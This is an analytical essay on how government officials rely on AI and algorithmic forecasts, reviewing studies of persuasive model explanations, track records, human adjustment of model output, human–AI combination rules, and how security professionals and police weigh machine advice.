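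The test closest to forecasting is in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). It resembles the business-school task of 2015. The 320 participants used a list of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time, came alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

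Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions significantly more often, but no style of explanation changed people's accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, even though participants learned the right answer after every case. Extremely persuasive explanations led to less reliance than neutral ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

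Language models can also argue well for either side of a question. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings of answers to common-sense questions, and the ratings shifted when people read model-written arguments for or against an answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models were more persuasive than human persuaders on a quiz that included forecasting questions. An official therefore learns little about a forecast's accuracy from how well it is argued.

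### Readers who already know something

Some readers get useful information from arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss a few of those questions with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, whether or not it was correct.

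The first discussion was about a question on which the student had been very confident. When the model disagreed, it persuaded students 84% of the time if its answer was true and 57% of the time if its answer was false. On the questions students had been least sure about, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. In the first experiment, the model persuaded them of true answers 76% of the time and of false ones 82% of the time, a difference that was not significant. True answers also had no advantage when the model gave only its answer, without arguments.

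The arguments therefore contained clues to the truth, but students could use them only on subjects where they already had firm views. This is a problem for governments, which need outside forecasts most on questions their own staff know little about. A desk officer with ten years' experience of a country may get a lot from a rationale about its army but nothing from one about a new virus.

People can miss even obvious signs that an answer is wrong. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent ones. As language models get better at writing, their wrong forecasts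 will probably contain fewer clues of this kind.

### Why the reasons may not explain the number

A rationale can be a good argument for a forecast without accurately describing how the system arrived at it. In two studies, models argued for answers that were already fixed. Steyvers and colleagues recorded each model's answer to the multiple-choice questions before asking the model to explain it. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, and it gave a plausible explanation whether or not the answer was right.

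Forecasting programs often combine several drafts, which makes their stated reasons even harder to interpret. Suppose three drafts give 4%, 7% and 20%. The median is 7% and the average is about 10%. If the program reports the median and takes its rationale from the middle draft, that rationale won't explain why the program uses the median or why one draft was so much higher. A program might also rely heavily on a market price but give a rationale about diplomatic history.

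Kim and colleagues warn that even developers find it extremely difficult to tell whether an explanation reflects a model's actual process, and cite research showing that it often doesn't. Nine of the 16 people they interviewed thought ChatGPT's explanations at least partly reflected how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this.

A faithful rationale may still not show why the probability should be one figure rather than another. Astral Codex Ten published a forecast that gave a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040. Its rationale described a chain of requirements that all had to be met and listed four obstacles. If the obstacles are independent and the project has a 50% chance of overcoming each, its overall chance is about 6%. With 40% for each it is about 3%, and with 60% about 13%. The rationale is consistent with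 all of these figures, so it can persuade a reader that success is unlikely, but the reader has to rely on the forecaster's record to choose 7% over 3% or 13%.

### What a reader can check

Readers can still test parts of a rationale, starting with the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Suppose a rationale counts three coups in 60 comparable country-years, a rate of 5% a year, and the forecast for next year is 30%. The rest of the rationale then has to justify a sixfold increase. Readers can also check whether the 60 cases are comparable. The forecast about colds should have included such a count for similar medical projects, but it did not.

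A reader can check the two or three claims that matter most to that forecast in a few minutes, without reading all 212 of its sources. One such claim was that common-cold infections fell only modestly during the Covid lockdowns, despite enormous changes in behaviour. If that is wrong, the case for pessimism is much weaker.

Some reasons are easy to verify. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) includes a forecast from 20 December 2013 that gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January. The forecaster's reason was that time was running out, which readers could confirm from the dates. The study scores rationales from forecasting tournaments on 60 features, such as whether the forecaster reasoned from past data.

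A good rationale should not count for too much, though. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes earlier research that used features of forecasts to predict what would happen. The language of the rationale was less useful than how extreme the probability was and how far it was from the group's consensus. That research had only 153 participants and ten questions, so the ranking is tentative.

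The most informative way to check a rationale is to test what would change the forecast. If a ceasefire is given as the main reason for a low probability of war, an official can run the forecaster several more times on the assumption that the ceasefire has collapsed. If the probability hardly moves, the ceasefire probably had little effect on the forecast. Forecasting systems can include a similar check. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), language models read each other's forecasts and rationales, and any model that revised its own forecast had to state the size of the change and the reason for it.

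### Track records and stated uncertainty

Jones and colleagues also compared the effects of arguments and a track record. In their third experiment, 420 students received advice on four questions from an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. On the fifth question, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student had been about 95% sure of. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer.

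| Form of the advice | Correct answers revealed? | Switched after four right answers from the assistant | Switched after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversation | yes | 67% | 21% |
| conversation | no | 38% | 48% |
| answer only | yes | 25% | 6% |
| answer only | no | 19% | 16% |

Students who could see the assistant's record used it to decide whether to follow the assistant. Those who couldn't were about as likely to follow an assistant that had just misled them four times as one that had been right every time (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation with the assistant, compared with 17% after seeing only its answer. Seeing a good record also made students more likely to accept the one false argument from an assistant that had been reliable.

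Jones and colleagues gave feedback within minutes, on questions with clear answers. Officials rarely get such feedback, so someone else has to compile the machine's forecasting record alongside the human one. Irlenbusch cites research by Dargnies and colleagues (2026) that found explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants did not make people more willing to accept it. Managers did delegate more after seeing their own errors.

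A track record describes the forecaster in general, but an official also needs to know how far to trust today's forecast, and stated uncertainty can help with that. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants did as well with a confidence score alone as with a score and an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's internal probability, though they tested this by selecting matching responses afterwards. People's own answers did not improve, because most did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

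A probability expresses uncertainty about the event, but it doesn't show how firm the estimate is. If a forecast is the median of three drafts from the same model, drafts of 28%, 30% and 33% give the same forecast as drafts of 5%, 30% and 70%. An official would want to know which set produced a forecast of 30%. Showing the range of the drafts would be easy, but it would be only a rough guide, since the drafts can all contain the same mistake.

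### "Unlikely" or 30%?

Words such as "likely" are easy to read, but readers disagree about what they mean. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

US intelligence agencies now define probability words by ranges, such as 20% to 45% for "unlikely". A fixed scale removes much of the ambiguity but still discards information. Suppose a forecaster's well-calibrated probabilities are spread evenly over that range, and the reader treats each one as the midpoint, 32.5%. The reader's average Brier score is then worse than the forecaster's by 0.25² / 12, or about 0.005, which is roughly the gap between the leading AI system and the superforecasters on ForecastBench's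 market questions.

The loss of precision matters more for rare events. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5% on the same scale, and a costly precaution could be worth taking at 5% but not at 1%.

Verbal expressions of confidence convey which answers are more certain. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were much less confident in a model's answer when it was worded as "not sure" than as "somewhat sure". Knowing the order may be enough for a general briefing, but a decision that depends on a threshold needs a number. Some people object that a figure such as 11% is too precise to be believable. Astral Codex Ten guesses, plausibly, that they will accept such figures more readily from a machine than from a person, because science fiction has taught them to imagine AI speaking that precisely.

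### What an AI label does to a policy text

Officials may read a rationale differently if they know that an AI wrote it. In a study by Keppeler (2024), cited by Irlenbusch, job candidates were less interested in public-sector offers after learning that they had been found using AI. But an AI label did not stop political messages from persuading Americans.

The evidence closest to government work comes from *Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024), a study of 366 people in eleven African and Asian countries. Most had a master's or doctorate, and about 35% described their influence on policy as high or very high. Each person received a blog post summarising research on food policy, written by either researchers or ChatGPT. The post came with a statement about who wrote it, which was true for some readers and false for others.

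| Actual author | Stated author | Estimated share rating the post's quality high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| researchers | researchers | 70% |
| researchers | AI | 60% |
| ChatGPT | researchers | 54% |
| ChatGPT | AI | 65% |

Readers rated ChatGPT's posts lower than the researchers' posts when the label named researchers as the authors, but not when it disclosed the use of AI. Keenan and colleagues conclude that honest disclosure removes the penalty for AI writing. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect was clearly significant on only one of their five measures of quality. The label alone had no significant effect on ratings, and neither the actual author nor the label changed how likely readers said they were to share the post or use it in a decision.

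Besides disclosing the use of AI, the label included an assurance that the researchers had reviewed and edited the text and took full responsibility for it. Readers may have been responding to that assurance, which an unreviewed machine forecast would not have.

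## What happens when people may adjust or review a machine forecast?

A ministry could try to build trust in machine forecasts by having an official review each one before anyone uses it. In experiments, people accept a model far more readily when they may change its forecasts, even slightly. But when people change an accurate model's forecasts, they usually make them less accurate. Human review therefore makes most sense when officials would otherwise ignore the forecast, or when the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't.

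### How much control people want

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2016 working paper published in a journal in 2018, tested whether people will use an imperfect model if they can alter its output. Participants predicted 20 high-school students' percentiles on a standardised mathematics test. Both they and a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student. The researchers told all participants that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

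Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Some who chose the model had to use its forecasts unchanged. Others could shift every forecast by a limited amount, or replace up to ten of the 20 with any number. The researchers also repeated the experiment with the airline task from 2015, in which the model missed by 4.3 ranks on average.

| Task | What people could change if they chose the model | Share choosing the model |
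|---|---|---|
| test scores, laboratory | nothing | 32% |
| | ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| | every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| test scores, online | nothing | 47% |
| | every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| airline passengers, online | nothing | 47% |
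| | ten of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 77% |
| | every forecast, by up to 5 ranks | 75% |

Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how often people chose the model. The model typically missed by 17.5 percentiles, so people limited to 2 can hardly have chosen it because they expected to correct its mistakes. People also used only part of the change they were allowed, moving forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2. The researchers concluded that people want some control but care little about how much. They did not test limits below 2 or above 10, so a purely symbolic adjustment might not persuade people to use the model.

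People want this control over human forecasts too. In another experiment, with about 2,000 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%. It raised the share choosing an earlier participant's forecasts by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%. The option to adjust apparently makes people more willing to commit to almost any outside forecast, which helps only if the forecast is good.

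### Accuracy, and trust after errors

In the test-score experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used it. In the airline task, people who could replace ten forecasts were no more accurate than people who could change nothing, even though far more of them chose the model. They changed those ten forecasts by an average of 4.2 ranks, about as much as the model's typical error. Limiting the size of each change therefore seems safer than limiting the number of changes.

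One group in the laboratory did not have to choose whether to use the model. They saw every model forecast and could use it as much as they liked. Their final forecasts were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. Seeing a good forecast first moved people's forecasts towards it and prevented the largest errors.

A third test-score experiment, with 818 people, examined what happens once people have seen errors. For the first ten forecasts, half the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for ten more forecasts.

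| Method chosen for the second round | Average error (percentiles) |
|---|---|
| own forecasts only | 24.50 |
| model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| model, unchanged | 18.20 |
| model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. People chose their own method, so those who picked different methods may also have differed in skill. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors. After the first round, people were about equally satisfied with limited and free adjustment, and less satisfied when they had to use the model unchanged.

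After learning how far off the first forecasts had been, more than 80% of people in every group used the model in some form in the second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had already been using it unchanged. Being able to adjust the model may have made people trust it more. Another explanation is that people who used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how hard the task was.

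The evidence that control makes people more tolerant of errors is weaker. An early draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reported that only people who could not change the model became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning their results. The accepted version moved those ratings to a supplement because participants were also considering two alternative methods when they gave the second set. The drop could have come from seeing those alternatives rather than the errors.

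### When a worse forecast is still a gain

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can make each forecast they accept less accurate and still improve accuracy overall. Suppose again that an official's errors have a spread of 20 points and the model's errors have a spread of 10. The table compares several ways of using the model, first when the official's and model's errors are independent and then when they have a correlation of 0.5.

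| What the official does | Spread of the final error, independent errors | Spread of the final error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| rejects the model | 20 | 20 |
| averages the two forecasts | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| accepts the model unchanged | 10 | 10 |
| moves halfway from the model to their own estimate, but never by more than 5 points | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| uses the best weight | 8.9 | 10 |

(The row with the 5-point limit assumes that errors follow a bell curve. The best weights on the model are still 0.8 and 1.)

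Averaging is worse than accepting the model but far better than rejecting it. Whether a ministry gains by permitting it depends on how many officials would have accepted the model anyway. Take the shares from the online test-score experiment, 47% without permission to adjust and about 70% with it, and assume that everyone who adjusts simply averages. The typical error across all officials, found by averaging the squared errors and taking the square root, is

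√(0.47 × 10² + 0.53 × 20²) ≈ 16.1 without permission, and

√(0.70 × 11.2² + 0.30 × 20²) ≈ 14.4 with it.

On these assumptions, letting officials adjust the forecast helps if fewer than about 64% of them would have accepted it unchanged. Above that level it does harm, because it lets people who would have used the model properly make its forecast less accurate.

With adjustments limited to 5 points, an official who always wants to move the forecast halfway to their own estimate, which is much too far, still ends up more accurate than the model alone if their errors are independent of the model's. A small adjustment towards a second opinion usually helps, and the limit prevents the large ones that do harm. If the errors overlap, any adjustment makes the forecast worse on average, but the limit reduces the harm considerably.

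A limit in percentage points doesn't work well for adjusting probabilities. Five points make little difference to a forecast of 40%, but they would let an official reduce a 5% chance of a pandemic to zero. Limiting the change in the odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) avoids this. If an official may change the odds by a factor of at most 1.5, a 40% forecast can move to anywhere between 31% and 50%, and a 5% forecast to between 3.4% and 7.3%.

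Any limit on adjustments becomes a problem when an official has decisive information that the model lacks. Participants who forecast students' mathematics test results had no such information, since they saw the same nine facts as the model. But an official who has just heard that a prime minister will resign tomorrow should raise a 10% forecast of the resignation to 90% or more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2009 study by Fildes and colleagues of experts in supply-chain companies, whose large adjustments improved the forecasts while their many small ones did not. A strict limit on size would have blocked the adjustments that helped.

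### Do pairs beat their better member?

People often defend human review by saying that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this claim with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

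Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The second result depended heavily on whether the person or the machine was better.

| Better partner when working alone | Combination compared with that partner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| the person | 0.46 better |
| the AI | 0.54 worse |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people the same kind of AI help on different tasks. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right only 55% of the time and the AI again 73%, but people overruled the AI badly and the combination was right only 69% of the time.

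Losses were typical when people chose between fixed options. Those tasks are closer to forecasting than the writing and design tasks, where combinations did somewhat better. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. But the results varied enormously between experiments and the AI systems were older, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular ministry.

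The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions that told participants the right answers as they went along. With such feedback, people and machines together did 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone. Without it, they did 0.17 worse, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

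Feedback seemed to matter more when the AI explained itself. Combinations did 0.31 worse than the better partner when there were explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when there were both, although the second estimate is uncertain and rests on only 24 results. Explanations plausibly become useful once people can learn which kinds go with right answers. But no study had varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

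### Independent estimates combined by a rule

In another approach, the person and the machine each make a forecast and a formula combines them, so the person doesn't have to decide how much weight to give the machine's forecast. According to Berger, Burton and colleagues, the benefits of combining independent judgments this way are well documented, but results are mixed when people see the AI's output before they decide.

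The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Combinations of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different kinds of error. Combining human and machine judgments can therefore improve accuracy even when the machine is already highly accurate.

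The main test on world events was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. A typical question asked for the price of petrol in Nairobi in a particular month. Benjamin and colleagues entered a system called SAGE, which they describe in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (2023). SAGE let people consult statistical models while forecasting, then combined the human and machine forecasts and corrected for overconfidence. According to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the weight given to each forecast depended on how similar the forecasts were and how accurate each method had been.

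Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 problems, and SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine help. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* concludes that hybrid systems like SAGE could cover more questions with fewer people. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from people seeing the models and how much came from the formula. It also doesn't show whether the people improved on the machine forecasts.

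A formula has a clear advantage over a reviewer because it lets a sceptical forecaster contribute an independent opinion without discarding the machine's. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, point to evidence that people in hybrid systems often mistrust the models and use them too little. But the formula's weights are hard to choose, because few officials have a record of their own forecasts and a plain average can be worse than the model alone.

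### A second person when the first disagrees

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for combining human and machine judgments that needs no weights. A person and a machine answer a yes-or-no question independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. A human therefore approves every decision, but overruling the machine takes two people.

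Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and all their errors are independent. The final answer is right with probability

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases where only the machine is wrong, and the third covers cases where only the first person is wrong.

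If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the rule is right 82.6% of the time. That is better than the machine alone and better than a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78.4% of the time. The rule also needs fewer people, an average of 1.4 per question, compared with 2.4 for the majority vote if the third person votes only to break a tie. But if the machine is right 90% of the time, the rule is right only 86.8% of the time. With people at 70%, the rule is better than the machine only if the machine is right less than about 84% of the time.

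Real people's errors overlap, which makes it harder to beat the machine. Berger, Analytis and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine judgments, including two of geopolitical forecasts. One, from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, had 111 people and 52 questions. The other, from ForecastBench, had 500 members of the public, 422 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model.

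The rule beat a three-person majority vote in all six cases, by about 10 percentage points in the first forecasting set and 4.5 in the second, and it used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the machine alone beat the rule in all six. The people answering the ForecastBench questions were not experts, so a panel of experienced analysts might have done better against a 2024 model. Amateurs would presumably do worse against the best systems of late 2026.

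A more basic problem for governments is that the rule works with yes-or-no answers, so the researchers counted any human forecast above 50% as "yes" and any below it as "no". This treats a 2% chance of war the same as a 45% chance, and most useful warnings give probabilities below 50%.

One solution is to change the cut-off above which a machine forecast counts as a "yes". The researchers tried every possible cut-off and found that adjusting it let them trade missed events against false alarms, which is hard to do with votes among people. A ministry might count any machine forecast above 10% as a vote to prepare, and ask its officials whether to prepare rather than whether the event is likely. An official who saw no need to prepare would then not have to persuade anyone, but a second official would consider the question independently before the ministry dropped it.

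### An early test with a language model

The people in these studies mostly saw just a number from the machine. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) let people exchange messages with an AI assistant. In November 2023, 991 online participants forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, the dollar-rouble exchange rate, and the number of commercial flights in operation. They had to send their assistant at least one message, and could then use it as much or as little as they liked.

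The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. Two ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best language models, without internet access. The researchers told the good assistant to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates, and the poor one to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group got an older, much weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts.

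When the researchers asked both GPT-4 Turbo assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one did worse on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, for example, compared with 20% for the good one. Yet people who used the poor assistant had errors 28% smaller than the control group's, and those who used the good one had errors 24% smaller. The difference between these two groups of users was not significant.

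One odd question, about Bitcoin's hash rate (a measure of the network's computing power), largely explains the tie. Some people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. The poor assistant's users gave much higher answers than the good assistant's users, and these happened to be closer because the true figure was enormous. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, a significant difference. Dropping the question is reasonable, but the researchers decided to do it after seeing the data.

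With that question removed, a deliberately bad adviser still seemed to help. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. Another likely reason is that few people know roughly how many commercial flights operate in a day, so even a rough figure prevents absurd guesses. Such a figure helps less when an official already knows the subject, and any bias in it does more harm. The control group also had an assistant, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without one.

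The poor assistant may have made the group's combined forecast worse even though it improved individual forecasts. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the group's median forecast was 0.28 with the poor assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the good assistant (in standard deviations of the control group's errors). A plausible explanation is that the shared assistant gave everyone's forecasts the same bias, which combining them cannot remove. With the Bitcoin question included, the group with the poor assistant had the most accurate median, so this finding too is only suggestive.

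The size of these gains is a poor guide to current systems because models have since improved. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4 forecast significantly worse than the median of a human crowd, but the leading systems now roughly match superforecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues themselves compare forecasting to chess, where a human partner added value from about 1994 to 2004, after which computers were much stronger than people.

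In principle, combining forecasters helps most when they are about equally accurate. If two forecasters each have an error spread of 10 points, averaging their forecasts reduces the spread to 7.1 if their errors are independent, 8.7 if the correlation is 0.5 and 9.7 if it is 0.9. A superforecaster and a leading AI system might therefore do better together than either would alone. Most officials are not superforecasters, so they are more like the people judging hotel reviews.

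### What a reviewer adds

None of these studies compared all four arrangements on the same questions, so the table pieces together evidence from different tasks.

| Arrangement | Evidence on accuracy | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| free adjustment | better than people alone, worse than limited adjustment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* | the reviewer often has important information that the machine lacks |
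| limited adjustment | about as good as the model unchanged in the same experiments | the machine is accurate, but officials would reject it if they could not change it |
| independent forecasts combined by a formula | SAGE beat people alone | many similar questions, with records for both forecasters |
| second person on disagreement | beat a three-person vote but not the machine, according to Berger, Analytis and colleagues | yes-or-no decisions that a person must approve |

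The last two arrangements require officials to make their own forecast before they see the machine's, which takes more work but keeps their judgment independent. Showing them the machine's forecast first saves time and prevents large errors.

A reviewer adds information when they know something the machine could not have found. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that people improve on quantitative models mainly when the data are sparse or leave out relevant context. A language-model forecaster has usually read the news, so the reviewer's advantage is limited to information such as confidential reports, private conversations and a sense of which public statements are bluffs. If secrecy rules allow it, the official can give this information to the forecaster and ask for a new forecast instead of guessing how much to adjust the old one.

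A reviewer who has read the same articles as the machine and just finds 30% "a bit high" is probably adding noise. The review may still be worthwhile if it leads officials to use an accurate forecast. But the experiment with an earlier participant's forecasts suggests that people can be led to accept a bad forecaster just as easily. An official's signature can then make a poor forecast look better than it is.

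A ministry can find out which kind of review it has by scoring both the machine's original forecast and the reviewed one. Small changes are hard to judge. If the true chance of an event is 30%, moving the forecast from 30% to 35% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025, which would take thousands of questions to detect. Large changes are much easier to assess and are also the most likely to reflect real information. A sensible policy would let reviewers make small changes freely but require a stated reason, or a second person's independent view, for large ones.

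## Do public officials treat machine advice as laboratory participants do?

Officials make many of the same mistakes with advice as students and online workers do, but they differ in two ways that matter for forecasts. Experienced professionals seem to give less weight to advice, whether it comes from people or machines. Officials also have duties that a forecast does not address, so they may believe a prediction and still not act on it. The evidence for both differences is limited. No published experiment appears to have given officials probability forecasts from a language model and measured how much the officials then changed their own forecasts.

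### National-security professionals

The closest study to that experiment dates from 2016, when Logg and colleagues showed forecasting advice to 70 people who worked in US national security. Most were government employees or contractors, and a government colleague had recruited them through email lists. They made forecasts at work more often than the 301 online workers who answered the same questions. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from an algorithm for some participants and from people for others.

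The professionals gave the advice less than the usual weight of about 0.3. This was not algorithm aversion, because they discounted human advice too.

Logg and colleagues also found that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate. The professionals and the online workers were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but when it came from an algorithm, the online workers followed it more and were more accurate. However, this result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was not very good on two of them.

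| Question | Advice | What happened | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Tesla deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016? | 20% | no, it delivered 76,230 | 0.04 |
| Will a Western government impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016? | 12% | yes, on 29 December | 0.77 |
| Will Britain formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017? | 54% | yes, in March | 0.21 |

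Someone who copied the advice would have averaged a score of 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Fewer than 4,000 cars decided one outcome, and two days decided another. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that professionals ignore advice, but a poor measure of how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

Discounting advice is not always a mistake, since people who know more than their adviser should give the advice less weight. It becomes a mistake when they overrate themselves. Take again the official with an error spread of 20 points and the model with a spread of 10, for which the best weight on the model is 0.8. If the official believes their own spread is only 5 points, the same formula gives

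5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2.

An official who overestimates their own accuracy would give the same low weight to advice from a colleague who was as accurate as the model. Better information about the model would help only partly, because the official's mistake is about their own accuracy.

The professionals probably weren't resisting numbers as such. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the common worry that precise probabilities bias people who make security decisions. Their survey experiments with national-security professionals produced evidence against it.

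### Army cadets and the aircraft task

Military officers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to identify targets, which might lead them to trust machines too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by repeating Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-identification experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

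The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, and when it was, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI.

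Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The young members of the public barely responded to either description.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' better judgment. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. Five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so adjusting for them may not remove the whole effect of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they all came from one country. In the adjusted comparison, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed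 wrong advice.

Rejecting a machine's correct output can be as deadly as following a wrong one. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In the experiment, cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%, so the two groups seemed equally prone to this error. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion.

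The numbers behind that conclusion look doubtful, because the 44% seems to include rounds in which cadets started with the right answer, the AI agreed, and they kept it. Four of the nine versions of the experiment's advice came from an AI, and half the rounds were easy, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516. If it covered only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet, it should include about half as many, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. Since the advice was right in only about half the rounds, anyone who rarely changed an answer would score close to 50% on this measure. The 44% is therefore weak evidence of how often cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them.

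The result on automation bias is more reliable, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if the AI contradicts them. The true difference may be larger than reported, since wrong advice contradicts only people who had the right answer at first, and cadets probably had it more often.

### Advice that officials already agree with

Police officers seem to follow machine advice mainly when it matches their own view. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, which uses data to recommend where police should act. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not change their trust.

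An officer has good reason to be more confident when a system agrees with them. Suppose the officer is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the system is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. But an officer who follows the system only when it agrees never changes a decision, and so is still right only 70% of the time overall. The system could improve decisions only where the two disagree, and in those cases it is right about 71% of the time. The same habit would, however, protect the public from a bad system.

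Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested a related habit that they call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Dutch citizens read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The citizens followed the algorithm no more than they followed the human, which the researchers count as a lack of automation bias. (That test can't rule out automation bias in the sense of wrongly following a machine, because people may wrongly follow both advisers.)

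In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

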